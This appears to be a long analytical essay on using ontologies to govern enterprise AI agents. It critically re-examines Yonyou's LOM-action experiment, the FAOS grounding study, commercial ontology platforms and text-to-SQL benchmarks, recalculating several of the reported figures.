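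The software logs every operation with its inputs, result and time, so that an auditor can repeat the sequence on a saved copy of the original graph. But the log in the audit-slot example appears to contain a mistake. It gives 10 as the sum of the slot numbers and then records that the company needs 10 slots. The slots are numbered from 0, and 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so a schedule with that sum can use at most five different slots.

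### Why a model can ignore a rule but not use a deleted node

A model processes a rule in its prompt along with the rest of the prompt, and the rule makes some replies more likely than others. Nothing outside the model stops it from naming a barred position. A shortest-path algorithm, by contrast, searches only the graph it receives, so once node B is removed, it can't return a route through B, however the user phrases the request. This assumes that the software also stops the model from putting B back, since some of LOM-action's functions create nodes and edges.

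The guarantee applies only after the deletion, and the earlier steps still depend on the model. In the expense example, a field in the event activates a rule the company registered earlier, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the current system does not yet work this way and leave automatic activation by the ontology to future work. For now, the event's text states the condition, for instance that only nodes with a certain value count, and the model has to turn it into the right function calls. If the model misses the condition, the three barred positions stay in the graph, and the algorithm may return a route through one of them.

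The model also makes the calls that delete the nodes and find the path. The researchers trained it to make them in the right order, but training does not guarantee that it will. In their error analysis, the model skipped a required call in some runs and got a node's name slightly wrong in others. LOM-action therefore moves much of the risk from the final decision to the translation of the event into operations. That is still an improvement, because it is much easier for a reviewer to compare three deleted nodes with a list of barred positions than to assess a paragraph of a model's reasoning.

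For an event as structured as this expense claim, ordinary code could read the type of claim, look up the rule, delete the nodes and run the algorithm without a language model. A model becomes useful when the input is free text. For example, a request to find the best approval route for an expense doesn't specify which part of the organisation and which policy apply.

For such requests, Zhu and colleagues propose that the system give a confidence score to each match between the user's words and an entry in the ontology. The system goes ahead if the score is high, asks the user if it is middling, and stops and records a possible gap in the ontology if it is low. This works only if the scores are a good guide to whether the matches are correct. An overconfident model would fail to ask the user in some of the cases where asking matters most.

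### Limits on input, process and output

LOM-action mostly limits the process, by changing the data that tools operate on. An ontology can also act before or after the model runs. In *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) call these three options input-side, process-side and output-side coupling. They describe FAOS, a commercial platform Tuan is affiliated with, which has more than 650 agents across 22 industries.

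On the input side, FAOS selects the relevant definitions from the ontology, converts them to ordinary text and adds them to the prompt, where they have no more force than any other instruction. The text is limited to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by default. If it is too long, FAOS gives priority to descriptions of roles, then facts about the industry, then rules about how work passes between people. Approval chains belong to the last group, so they are among the first things it cuts.

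FAOS also uses the ontology to decide which tools an agent can see. Each industry has a minimum quality score for tools, which is higher in regulated industries such as healthcare. A tool used in several industries must meet the highest of their minimums. Restricting the agent's tool list is a firmer limit than text in a prompt, as long as the scaffold refuses calls to tools not on the list.

Process-side coupling includes approval gates for sensitive operations and rules that pass a case to a supervisor when the agent's confidence is low. FAOS has some of these controls.

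Output-side coupling would compare the model's answer with the ontology before anyone acts on it. Tuan and Sanyal propose this but have not built it, and they point out that an agent can therefore receive perfect context and still break a rule in its answer. Their formal test for an answer *a* and an ontology *O* is

valid(*a*, *O*) ⟺ *O* ⊭ ¬*a*

which means that an answer is valid unless the ontology implies that it is false. This is a weak test. If the ontology contains nothing about a customer's balance, an invented balance passes. Tuan and Sanyal also list stricter requirements, such as using only terms that the ontology defines and giving figures only within its ranges. The second of these could reject the truth. Their ontology records the healthy range for each business measure, and if the checker used that range, an accurate report of a very bad quarter would fail.

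The paper ranks systems from level 0, with no ontology, to level 5, where the ontology limits input, process and output, and grows with experience. It places FAOS at levels 2 to 3. A supplier that says an ontology "grounds" its agents could mean any level from 1 upwards, and at level 1 the ontology only supplies text for the prompt.

### Accurate records of wrong decisions

An ontology can be wrong, incomplete or out of date. Suppose the vice-president of operations changes jobs on Friday and nobody updates the ontology until Wednesday. On Tuesday, LOM-action would activate the correct rule, delete the correct nodes and send a claim to someone who no longer has authority to approve it. The log would be complete, but replaying it would not expose the mistake. The replay would start from the same outdated graph and produce the same route, so it would show an auditor only that the system had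 followed the ontology.

The way the software works can cause such delays. Microsoft's ontology product is part of Fabric IQ, a set of tools within its Fabric data platform. According to Microsoft's documentation, changes in the source data, such as new rows, do not appear in the ontology until someone refreshes it.

Other errors come from poor modelling. John Beverley, who teaches applied ontology at the University at Buffalo, gives several examples in *Commercializing Ontology* (APA Blog, 2026), including confusing a role with the person who holds it. If an ontology assigned sign-off authority to a named manager instead of to the position, that manager could keep approving claims after a transfer, and the successor would be unable to approve any.

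Like Agent A's failures, errors in an ontology recur in the same kinds of case, so they are easier to find than random errors. Correcting a definition once fixes all future cases, but until then the error affects every program that shares the definition.

When an ontology is corrected over time, auditors need to know which version was in force when the system made a decision. Zhu and colleagues plan to link each audit record to a version but have not yet done so.

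### Who decides what a customer is

A company might have a rule that customers with overdue invoices cannot place new orders. If "customer" means a single legal entity, a business that owes money can keep ordering through a subsidiary. If it means a whole corporate group, one unpaid invoice can block forty subsidiaries that have always paid on time. Sales staff would probably prefer the first definition and credit controllers the second. An ontology can state either definition precisely, but logic cannot determine which one the company should adopt.

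Gruber said in the 2004 interview that "every ontology is a treaty" among people who have some motive for sharing. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, quoted in *Diplomacy, not technology* (Connolly, 2012), adds that in some fields rival factions each promote their own ontology. In others, he says, the established leaders oppose having any, because a common one would help their competitors.

In medical research, for example, common data elements are standard ways to record such things as pain, sleep and anxiety so that researchers can compare clinical trials. Barry Smith, Beverley's colleague at Buffalo, works on these elements and reports that different research groups were allowed to submit their own lists, which defeated the purpose.

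A company can settle definitions more easily than a research community because a senior manager can impose them. But it still needs institutional governance, including people with the authority to choose definitions, a procedure for changing them and a record of who approved each change. Zhu and colleagues recognise this in their design. Their system would propose new ontology entries based on past decisions, but a human reviewer would have to approve each one before it took effect. Ontological governance therefore depends on institutional governance, because software can enforce a definition only after someone has chosen it.

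### How language models build ontologies

People have traditionally written ontologies by hand, which is slow and expensive, but language models now do part of the work. *Construct, Align, and Reason* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that Yonyou uses to build an ontology from a company's databases and documents.

Old databases often fail to record which columns refer to the same thing. For example, "supplier code" in one table may correspond to "vendor number" in another. Zhang and Zhu's software scores each pair of columns *c* and *c*′ as

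Φ(*c*, *c*′) = λ₁*N* + λ₂*T* + λ₃*O* + λ₄*K*

where *N* is the similarity of their names, *T* is whether their data types are compatible, *O* is how far their values overlap in a random sample of 1,000 records, and *K* is how well they fit a pattern such as one supplier having many invoices. The λs are weights. If the total exceeds a threshold, the software links the columns.

A language model reads documents in overlapping chunks and extracts entities and the relationships among them. Software then merges different names for the same entity. One of its tests matches names that are at least 85 percent alike in spelling. "Vendor 1042" and "Vendor 1043" differ in one character out of 11, so they are about 91 percent alike and would match. Unless a later step separated them, the ontology would treat the two suppliers as one.

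*Unifying Ontology Construction and Semantic Alignment for Deterministic Enterprise Reasoning at Scale* (Zhu, 2026) also describes how to merge whole ontologies. Software matches similar concepts, and a language model decides which should take priority when they conflict. A program called a reasoner then checks the result for contradictions. Zhu reports 88.8 percent accuracy at predicting missing relationships.

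The reasoner cannot catch most errors of that kind. If the model wrongly infers that the head of marketing can approve equipment purchases, the statement is false but contradicts nothing else in the ontology. When a model ranks one definition of "customer" above another, it settles a question that the sales and credit departments would have argued about, possibly without anyone in either department noticing.

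Governing one language model with an ontology that another one wrote can make sense, though it may seem circular. People can review an entry once, before any decision depends on it, whereas a model's direct answers need checking every time. The benefit depends on how carefully they review. Beverley finds AI useful for first drafts of definitions and for suggesting links between datasets, but cautions that a polished definition can still be wrong. A reviewer with thousands of well-written entries to approve may not read them closely enough to notice errors.

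### Commercial platforms

Palantir made the word "ontology" familiar to many businesses. *Core concepts*, part of Palantir's documentation, compares a type of object to a data table, an object to a row, and a link between objects to a join between tables. Compared with tables, the ontology mainly adds control over changes. An "action type" defines a set of changes a user can make at once, and roles determine who has access to what. An overview by Palantir calls the objects and links "semantic" elements and the actions, functions and security rules "kinetic" ones. If a company let an agent alter its data only through these actions, the agent could change a claim's approver only in ways the company had defined in advance.

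Beverley argues that an operational platform such as Palantir's can move and display data, and help people act on them, without preserving what an organisation's terms mean. Beverley therefore distinguishes such a platform from an authoritative model of those meanings, and has a professional interest in the distinction as president of a non-profit that validates ontologies and issues credentials. The criticism matters more for some purposes than for others. Two government agencies that exchange data need to mean the same thing by "casualty", whereas a company that wants to stop an agent from paying an invoice twice needs an enforceable limit on actions and may need only a rough definition of "invoice".

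Microsoft's ontology similarly defines types of entity, their properties and their relationships, and binds these to the company's data. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, which the software converts into database queries. A company can build its ontology by hand or, according to Microsoft's *Create an ontology with Fabric IQ*, generate one from the data models behind its existing Power BI reports. Generating it is quicker, but any faulty definitions in the reports are likely to carry over.

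Microsoft has also added rules. *What's next for Fabric IQ Ontology*, a March 2026 post on the company's community site (chafia, 2026), gave the example of a rule that alerts staff when stock falls below a certain level. Such a rule responds to a situation, whereas LOM-action's rules remove options before a decision. The post also announced that an agent for business operations would soon be able to consult the ontology as a source of knowledge. That would be input-side coupling in Tuan and Sanyal's terms, unless other software also enforced the rules. For institutional governance, Microsoft documents auditing, records of where data came from and, in a planning tool, approval steps for changes.

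These products are new. In late August 2026, Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, judged Fabric IQ incomplete for production use and said it required substantial data governance work. About a month later, LeMagIT's *Ontologies et agents IA* (2026) reported that Microsoft had made the product generally available. Customers welcomed it, but one, the electrical distributor Sonepar, warned that building the necessary ontologies remained an organisational challenge.

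## The LOM-action experiment and what it shows

Zhu and colleagues use a single experiment to support their claim that trustworthy enterprise AI does not depend on model scale. They compared LOM-action, their system for applying business rules to a copy of a company's approval graph, with two general-purpose models. LOM-action answered more questions correctly and followed the expected steps far more often. But the researchers did not vary the size of any model, and they trained only LOM-action on the tasks.

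### Three models and eleven tasks

The language model inside LOM-action is Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,200 worked examples, 200 for each of 11 tasks, to teach it which tools to call and in what order. They compared it with ByteDance's Doubao-1.8 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3.2. Both ran zero-shot, meaning without any examples of the tasks beforehand, and had the same 19 tools for searching and changing graphs.

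Each task had 100 test questions about newly generated graphs of 20 to 30 nodes and 30 to 60 edges. Eight tasks involved no business rule. They included listing a node's neighbours and calculating how much could flow through a network. Two more covered connections and shortest paths after a rule had excluded part of the graph, as in the expense example. The last was the audit-slot task from the reorganisation example.

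Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a real enterprise ontology can have hundreds of thousands of nodes and many gaps and errors. They have not shown that their results hold for such an ontology, or measured how quickly the system handles a stream of events.

### Tool-chain F1 and illusive accuracy

The researchers scored each model in two ways. Accuracy is the share of final answers that exactly match the correct one. Tool-chain F1 compares the model's tool calls with a reference list. If the model makes *m* calls, the list contains *n* and *M* of them match, then

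*P* = *M*/*m*, *R* = *M*/*n*, *F*1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A call matches only if it uses the same tool and required arguments as the reference call in the same position. A model that makes no calls scores 0.

For the expense claim, the reference list would have three calls: find the barred positions, delete them and find the shortest path. An agent that made the first two correctly and got the third wrong would score 0.67. An agent that first looked at a summary of the graph and then made all three calls correctly would score 0, because each call would be one place late. These scores assume a literal reading of the definition, but that reading fits the researchers' statement that skipping the deletion step gives a score of 0. A more lenient rule would give partial credit to an agent that only searched for the path.

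Zhu and colleagues define "illusive accuracy" as accuracy minus F1. A high value means that a model often reaches the right answer without making the expected calls.

### Results

Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then tool-chain F1, in percent.

| Task | LOM-action | Doubao-1.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four basic questions about nodes and edges | 100 / 100 | 99.5 / 0 | 99.5 / 0 |
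| Summary of the graph | 88 / 100 | 94 / 0 | 78 / 92 |
| Details of a node | 100 / 100 | 16 / 0 | 86 / 6 |
| Matching and maximum flow | 100 / 100 | 100 / 1 | 80 / 14 |
| Connection under a rule | 100 / 99 | 66 / 33 | 64 / 35 |
| Shortest path under a rule | 98 / 96 | 98 / 60 | 96 / 67 |
| Audit slots | 46 / 100 | 8 / 22 | 0 / 41 |
| All 11 tasks, as reported | 93.8 / 98.7 | 80.0 / 24.4 | 80.2 / 36.2 |
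| All 11 tasks, recalculated | 93.8 / 99.5 | 80.0 / 10.6 | 80.2 / 24.5 |

The accuracy totals are correct, but the F1 totals are not. The researchers describe the totals as plain averages over the 11 tasks, and the last row shows what the task scores actually average to. The mistake understates LOM-action's advantage, because LOM-action's F1 is more than nine times Doubao's, not four times as reported. With the corrected F1 totals, illusive accuracy rises from the reported 0.56 to 0.69 for Doubao and from 0.44 to 0.56 for DeepSeek.

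The error analysis doesn't match the task scores either. Zhu and colleagues attribute 47 percent of LOM-action's 68 errors to the audit-slot task, but its 46 percent accuracy on that task means 54 errors, or 79 percent of the total. They also say that skipped tool calls caused the errors in graph summaries, although LOM-action has a perfect F1 on that task.

The number of questions is uncertain too. All 33 accuracy figures, one for each model and task, are even-numbered percentages. This would be very unlikely with 100 questions per task, but a single run of 50 questions would produce it. A smaller test would make the results less precise but would not overturn the largest differences.

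The researchers report a 95 percent confidence interval of 100 to 100 percent for LOM-action's perfect scores, which implies that the system never makes errors. But a system that fails 3 percent of the time would get 100 questions in a row right about once in 20 attempts. A company using such a system for 1,000 expense claims a month could therefore see a perfect test result and still send about 30 claims to the wrong person every month.

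Zhu and colleagues posted the paper on 1 April 2026, with the same F1 totals, and a second version six days later repeated the headline figures. Nobody outside Yonyou appears to have replicated the experiment. The company also has a commercial interest in the result. On 24 February it launched the technology that LOM-action extends, according to Utusan Malaysia's *Yonyou Unveils the Large Ontology Model (LOM)* (2026).

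### Where the accuracy gap comes from

LOM-action's lead over Doubao in accuracy comes entirely from three tasks: node details (84 points), audit slots (38) and connections under a rule (34). Doubao was slightly ahead on the other eight tasks combined, 98.8 percent to 98.3.

The largest of these differences is in looking up a node's details, which involves no rule and has no obvious connection with governance. DeepSeek succeeded at this 86 percent of the time, so Doubao's 16 percent may reflect a problem with the format of its answers or calls. Without that task, LOM-action's lead over Doubao falls from 13.8 points to 6.8. Its lead over DeepSeek is spread across more tasks, though three-quarters of it comes from audit slots, connections under a rule and maximum flow.

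Models may also score better on the audit-slot task if they have learned its convention for ordering the roles. The method takes each role in turn and assigns it the lowest slot not already held by a conflicting role. The answer is the sum of the slot numbers, which depends on the order. Suppose there are four roles in a row, and each conflicts only with those next to it. Assigning slots from left to right gives 0, 1, 0, 1, with a sum of 2. Starting with the two ends gives 0, 1, 2, 0, with a sum of 3. Both schedules avoid every conflict, but an exact-match test accepts only one sum. Zhu and colleagues attribute LOM-action's errors to this ambiguity, but LOM-action had seen 200 examples of the expected answer, while its rivals had seen none.

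### Correct answers without tool calls

On the four basic tasks, both rivals were almost always right but had an F1 of 0. To find out why, the researchers read 50 of Doubao's answers to questions about whether two nodes were connected. Doubao answered 47 correctly without calling a tool and made badly formed calls in the other three. The researchers conclude that it relied on "parametric knowledge", meaning what it had learned in training.

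That explanation cannot be right, because the graphs were new. A model might guess half the answers to yes-or-no questions, but it could not list a node's neighbours without access to the graph. Doubao listed them correctly every time, so the prompt almost certainly contained the text of the graph. The paper's description of the system supports this, since the "static graph" is "in context" when no rule applies, and the model can read it there directly. Zhang and Zhu also found, in an earlier Yonyou experiment whose write-up mentions no tool calls, that most advanced models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, were close to perfect on basic graph questions.

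If the graph was in the prompt, Doubao did not need a tool. No rule had changed the graph on these tasks, so Doubao also did not use the "wrong graph", as Zhu and colleagues claim it did. A person who can see on an organisation chart that two departments are linked can answer properly without running a search program.

Other benchmarks treat unnecessary calls differently. *When2Tool*, the benchmark in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), measures the number of calls alongside accuracy, which shows whether a method avoids unnecessary ones. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) accepts a correct solution that uses fewer calls than the reference, counts it as more efficient, and keeps tool matching as a secondary diagnostic. Zhu and colleagues make F1 their main measure, which gives a large advantage to the only model trained to make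 the reference calls and so partly builds their conclusion into the scoring.

About 82 percent of LOM-action's F1 lead over each rival comes from the eight tasks without a rule. The simulation that is supposed to explain the lead is not used in those tasks. The comparison would have been fairer if the rivals had at least been told to answer only through the tools.

### When a rule removes part of the graph

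LOM-action's strongest result is on questions about whether two nodes are still connected after a rule excludes some of the others. It answered all of them correctly, while Doubao got 66 percent right and DeepSeek 64 percent. The difference is far too large to be chance, even with only 50 questions. This kind of mistake matters in practice, for example when a system treats an approval route as open even though it runs through someone who cannot sign.

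Zhu and colleagues say that the rivals skipped the simulation and searched the full graph, but the reported F1 scores show that this is false for many of the runs. A run that skips the simulation scores 0, and no run can score more than 1, so Doubao's average F1 of 0.33 means that it made at least one expected call in at least a third of its runs. For shortest paths under a rule, the same reasoning gives a share of at least 60 percent for Doubao and at least 67 percent for DeepSeek.

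The rivals' high accuracy on shortest paths is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. The researchers attribute it to luck, because the shortest path in the full graph often survives the rule. But if a rule leaves the shortest path intact, the two nodes are still connected, so a model that ignored rules should do at least as well on connections as on paths. Both rivals scored more than 30 points lower on connections. Perhaps the two tasks used different kinds of graph, or the rivals answered the connection task in the wrong format. In either case, only one of the two rule tasks is evidence that LOM-action gives better answers.

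Even that task is weak evidence for an ontology, because LOM-action received the rule as text, just as the competing systems did. Its perfect score suggests that training can teach a fairly small model to apply a written rule reliably, which weakens the argument that a company cannot rely on written rules because models treat them as soft preferences.

### What an auditor needs

The researchers' main reply to criticism of F1 is that an auditor needs the recorded steps as well as the answer. A correct answer with no tool calls leaves the auditor nothing to replay. If an employee disputes a rejected claim, the company has to show which rule it applied and to what data, and a model's statement that no route exists doesn't show either. This is a good reason to prefer LOM-action for contested decisions, even where Doubao is equally accurate.

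However, F1 is a poor measure of what the auditor needs. An agent that checks for an edge by listing a node's neighbours would leave a complete record but still score 0 if the reference used another tool. LOM-action also has a perfect F1 on the audit-slot task, even though more than half its answers are wrong. The log records how it built the graph, but the mistakes occur afterwards, in the scheduling.

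Zhu and colleagues suggest rough deployment thresholds of at least 0.90 for F1 and at most 0.30 for illusive accuracy. On the audit-slot task, LOM-action's F1 is 1.00 and its illusive accuracy is 0.46 − 1.00 = −0.54, so it meets both. A system that made the expected calls but was always wrong would also meet them. It would be better to measure accuracy and, separately, the share of decisions that an auditor can reproduce from the log by any valid route.

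### Training, scale and the ontology

All three models had the same tools and received the rules as text, so the experiment did not compare a governed system with an ungoverned one. The clearest difference between LOM-action and the other two was that it had been trained on the tasks.

Zhu and colleagues accept that training explains part of the accuracy gap but deny that it explains the gap in F1. They argue that fine-tuning teaches a model to give good answers in a subject, while their method teaches it to follow the right steps. But they taught LOM-action those steps by fine-tuning it on examples. They also acknowledge that they have yet to run an important comparison, which they plan to do, with the same 27-billion-parameter model trained on the same examples but without the simulation training. This would help separate the effect of their method from that of training in general, but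 it would still involve only one size of model.

Yonyou's earlier work suggests that training can have a large effect. Zhang and Zhu tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 190 graph questions. It scored 89 percent with all its training and 62 percent without the stage that taught it to carry out instructions about graphs. The 28-point difference is twice LOM-action's lead in accuracy over either rival.

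The company also varied model size in a separate experiment on 19 graph tasks. Zhu reports that a trained model with 4 billion parameters averaged 93 percent and one with 32 billion averaged 94 percent. The larger model did better on some tasks, scoring 88 percent compared with 77 on summaries and 88 percent compared with 84 on shortest paths. Qwen2.5-32B, an untrained model of the same size, scored 0 on a task where the trained 32-billion-parameter model scored 92 percent.

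These figures are better evidence against the importance of scale than anything in the LOM-action experiment. They suggest that, for narrow tasks with plenty of examples, training matters much more than an eightfold increase in parameters. But the trained models had little room to improve, and the comparison didn't include a version without the ontology. It supports the claim that specialised training matters more than scale, not the claim that governance does.

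The choice of comparison models also limits the conclusion. Doubao and DeepSeek differ from Qwen in maker, training data and design as well as size, so no difference in their scores can be attributed to size alone. DeepSeek published its model in December 2025, and the largest models of late 2026 are much more capable.

### An experiment that would test the claim

To compare governance with scale, researchers would have to vary each independently. They could test a small and a large model from the same family, giving both the same rules under two conditions. In one, the rules would be text in the prompt. In the other, software would apply them from an ontology before the model could choose a route. All four combinations would have the same tools and the same amount of training, with the training suited to each condition.

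Let *Y*(*g*, *s*) be the accuracy of a model of size *s*, with *g* = 1 if software enforces the ontology's rules and *g* = 0 if they are only text. The ontology's benefit at size *s* is *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, *s*). The benefit of scale for a given *g* is *Y*(*g*, large) − *Y*(*g*, small). The following results are invented to show how these are calculated.

| | Rules as text | Rules enforced by software |
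|---|---|---|
| Small model | 70% | 95% |
| Large model | 92% | 97% |

The ontology would add 25 points to the small model and only 5 to the large one. Using the larger model would add 22 points without the ontology and 2 with it. The replacement claim would hold, because the small model with the ontology would beat the large model without it by 95 to 92. The comparison claim would depend on cost, because a company that started with the small model and written rules could gain almost as much from a larger model as from an ontology.

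Scores of 95 and 92 percent alone could not distinguish this case from one in which the small model also scored 95 percent with written rules. The LOM-action experiment is even less conclusive, because its small model had training that the others lacked.

Each combination should also run without task-specific training, since many companies use models as they come. A third model size would help show whether the ontology's benefit shrinks steadily as models grow. The rule should change the correct answer to every test question, so that a model that ignored it could not be right by luck. The researchers should also record how many decisions an auditor can reproduce and what each option costs to build and run.

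The test would need to be larger than Yonyou's. Researchers would need about 430 questions for each combination, with no questions shared between combinations, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 90 and 95 percent accuracy at the usual 5 percent significance level. Using the same questions throughout would probably reduce that number. With Yonyou's method of generating graphs, several hundred questions would be cheap to produce, and most of the cost would be in training the models.

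## What an ontology adds when the model stays the same

The LOM-action experiment changed too much at once to show what an ontology adds. Other researchers have kept the model fixed and changed the business information they gave it, which engineers call grounding. Their experiments test the argument's second premise, that correct answers in an organisation depend on local facts and rules absent from training data. If the premise is true, the same model should do much better once it has those facts and rules. The experiments also help show whether this information needs to come from an ontology or ordinary documents are enough.

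### An experiment with 1,800 runs

Tuan and Sanyal tested the ontologies of FAOS, the agent platform that Tuan developed, on 50 tasks. Ten tasks came from each of five regulated industries: financial technology, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. A task might ask a model to define a term, interpret a business measure, name the relevant regulations or analyse a problem from the viewpoint of a particular job. The model attempted each task under four conditions:

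1. No grounding: the prompt contained nothing about the industry.
2. Documents: the prompt included eight paragraphs about the industry, some 2,000 tokens in all.
3. Ontology: the prompt included structured definitions of roles, terms, measures and hand-offs, some 3,000 tokens in all.
4. Ontology and judge: the prompt was the same as with the ontology alone, but another model then scored the answer and flagged it if it was poor.

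Tuan and Sanyal call the documents condition RAG, although the paragraphs were always in the prompt and no search took place. With three repetitions, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B each completed 600 runs, for a total of 1,800. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded every answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Industry | No grounding | Documents | Ontology | Ontology and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
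| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

These scores probably combine all three models, although Tuan and Sanyal give 120 runs per industry, which is the number for a single model. The ontology's average gain in the table is 0.19, the same as the average gain across all three models. For Claude, their main model, they report a gain of only 0.15.

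Local knowledge helped a great deal. The ontology significantly improved all three models' use of figures and their consistency with an assigned role. It did not significantly improve any model's terminology, and it improved the citing of regulations only for Qwen.

However, the documents scored higher than the ontology on average and in three of the five industries. For Claude, the two did not differ significantly on any measure. The ontology's only significant advantage was in how consistently Gemma kept to its role.

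The judge made no significant difference either, because it could flag an answer but not change it. Tuan and Sanyal designed it this way to keep the comparison fair, and they expect the benefit in practice to come from sending flagged answers to a person. The model had the same prompt with and without the judge, so any difference between the two sets of scores is chance. That difference was 0.08 in financial technology and 0.47 on one task about card-payment security. The documents' average lead of 0.06 is therefore weak evidence that documents are better, but the experiment offers even less support for the view that a model needs an ontology.

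Tuan and Sanyal reply that the documents were unusually good because the paragraphs came from the ontology's own source material. A typical company's documents are messier, and a search may miss the right passage. This is a fair point, but it supports the ontology as a way for people to organise knowledge, not as the best way to present that knowledge to a model. The ontology also took up 40 to 60 percent more of the prompt than the documents, and the researchers have not yet compared the two at equal length.

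The experiment probably overstates the benefit of grounding in general. The correct answers came from the ontology. For figures, the score was the share of values in an answer that fell within the ontology's ranges, so a model given those ranges had an advantage over one without them. Claude graded its own answers and those of the other models, and no human expert checked the grades. Tuan and Sanyal cite research in which experts and model judges agreed only 64 to 68 percent of the time. They estimate that disagreement on that scale would reduce the gain on figures from 0.37 to about 0.24. These problems affect the comparison between documents and ontology less, because the documents had the same source as the correct answers.

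### Smaller gains where the model knows the subject

The ontology helped least where the model's training had already covered the subject best, which Tuan and Sanyal call the "inverse parametric knowledge effect". The gain was 0.15 for Claude, 0.20 for Gemma and 0.22 for Qwen. It averaged about 0.29 in the two Vietnamese industries and 0.12 in the other three. All the questions were in English, so the larger gain in the Vietnamese industries was probably due to sparse training data on Vietnamese regulations rather than to the language.

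Part of the effect is arithmetic. No score can exceed 1, so a model that starts lower has more room to improve. If *U* is the score without grounding and *G* the score with it, the share of the available room that grounding fills is

(*G* − *U*) / (1 − *U*)

For the three English-language industries, the average score rose from 0.67 to 0.79, which closed 37 percent of the gap to a perfect score. For the Vietnamese industries, it rose from 0.46 to 0.75, which closed 54 percent. The Vietnamese industries still improved more by this measure, but the difference is smaller than in the raw gains.

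On some well-known topics, the ontology made answers worse. Claude's score fell from 0.81 to 0.50 on an insurance measure called the combined ratio, and from 1.00 to 0.42 on the card-security task. Tuan and Sanyal suspect that the added text displaced what the model already knew. If so, adding documents should also have lowered the scores, but Claude scored 0.93 and 1.00 with them. The format or content of the ontology text is a likelier cause. The drop on the card-security task may also have been chance, since the same prompt scored 0.89 with the judge.

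*Does "AI-Ready Data" simply mean "Good Data Modeling"?*, by the database company MotherDuck, reports a similar pattern from a different kind of test. Models answered 500 questions about 11 small databases, with and without comments explaining each column. The comments raised accuracy by about 1 point on one set of questions and 0.2 on the other. They raised it by 8.7 points on the database that models found hardest, but lowered it by 2.9 points on one of the easiest, where the column names were already clear. The second premise is therefore weak for a small, well-labelled database, because much of the local knowledge is in the names. MotherDuck had an interest in this result, since it had argued earlier that companies might not need a formal layer of definitions.

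### Questions about company databases

Most of the other evidence comes from text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question in everyday language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Researchers can grade the model's query by comparing its output with that of an expert's query.

In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance database with 13 tables. With only the table definitions, GPT-4 answered 16.7 percent correctly. When given an ontology of the insurance business and asked to write queries for a knowledge graph instead, it answered 54.2 percent correctly. On questions that needed more than four tables, its accuracy rose from zero to between 36 and 39 percent.

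The experiment behind this result, which is often cited in favour of ontologies, changed several things at once. The ontology added business terms that the table definitions lacked. GPT-4 also wrote its queries in a different language, and a mapping that people had prepared in advance converted each query into SQL, which probably spared GPT-4 much of the work of combining tables. Sequeda and colleagues worked at data.world, whose software ran the queries.

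Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, tested whether the advantage had lasted, using 11 questions from the same benchmark. They work at dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines a semantic layer as a formal mapping between business concepts and database tables, with standard definitions of measures and limits on how queries can combine tables. In dbt's version, the model chooses a measure, such as total losses, and the categories to break it down by. Ordinary software then writes the SQL.

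Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of direct SQL and then of the semantic layer, in percent.

| Questions | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight that the layer covered | 26.9 / 83.1 | 62.5 / 100 | 51.2 / 100 |
| Three that it did not cover | 48.3 / 0 | 70.0 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| All 11 | 32.7 / 60.5 | 64.5 / 72.7 | 64.5 / 72.7 |
| All 11, after adding three tables | not tested | 90.0 / 98.2 | 84.1 / 100 |

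The semantic layer's advantage on the questions it covered fell from 56 points in 2023 to 38 with Sonnet and 49 with GPT-5.3 Codex. Its advantage on all 11 questions fell from 28 points to 8. Three questions linked too many tables for the layer to handle, and GPT-5.3 Codex answered all three correctly without it.

To close that gap, Ganz and Perigaud had a language model combine some of the old tables into three new ones. For Sonnet, this raised the accuracy of direct SQL by 25.5 points, and the semantic layer added only another 8.2. The new tables therefore improved accuracy more than the layer did, but the test had only 11 questions, so each one counts for about 9 points. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports a perfect score on the same questions for his company's product, which profiles the database automatically and needs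 no hand-built layer.

### Content matters more than form

A formal layer may help because of the information it contains or because of its structure. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested the information alone in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*. They gave three leading models 99 usable questions about a retailer's database, with and without a text document of about 9,000 characters. An analyst had written the document to explain the retailer's measures and conventions, but nothing forced the models to follow it.

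Accuracy rose from 50.5 to 67.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, from 46.5 to 68.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.5 to 68.7 for GPT-5.4. General knowledge would not have prevented many of the corrected mistakes. For example, the inventory table held a new stock count for each day, and models without the document often added the daily counts together, reporting about a thousand times too much stock. The data also ended in 2009, so a question about "last quarter" returned nothing unless the model counted back from that year.

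The researchers deliberately included questions that depended on such conventions, so their choice of questions partly explains the size of the gain. They also work at Cube, which sells semantic layers. But their result is weak evidence for Cube's product, because a text document provided the whole benefit. MotherDuck's *Trust the agents you build on your data* (2026) reports a similar improvement, from 50 to 73 percent on 40 questions, with a 450-line guide to business terms.

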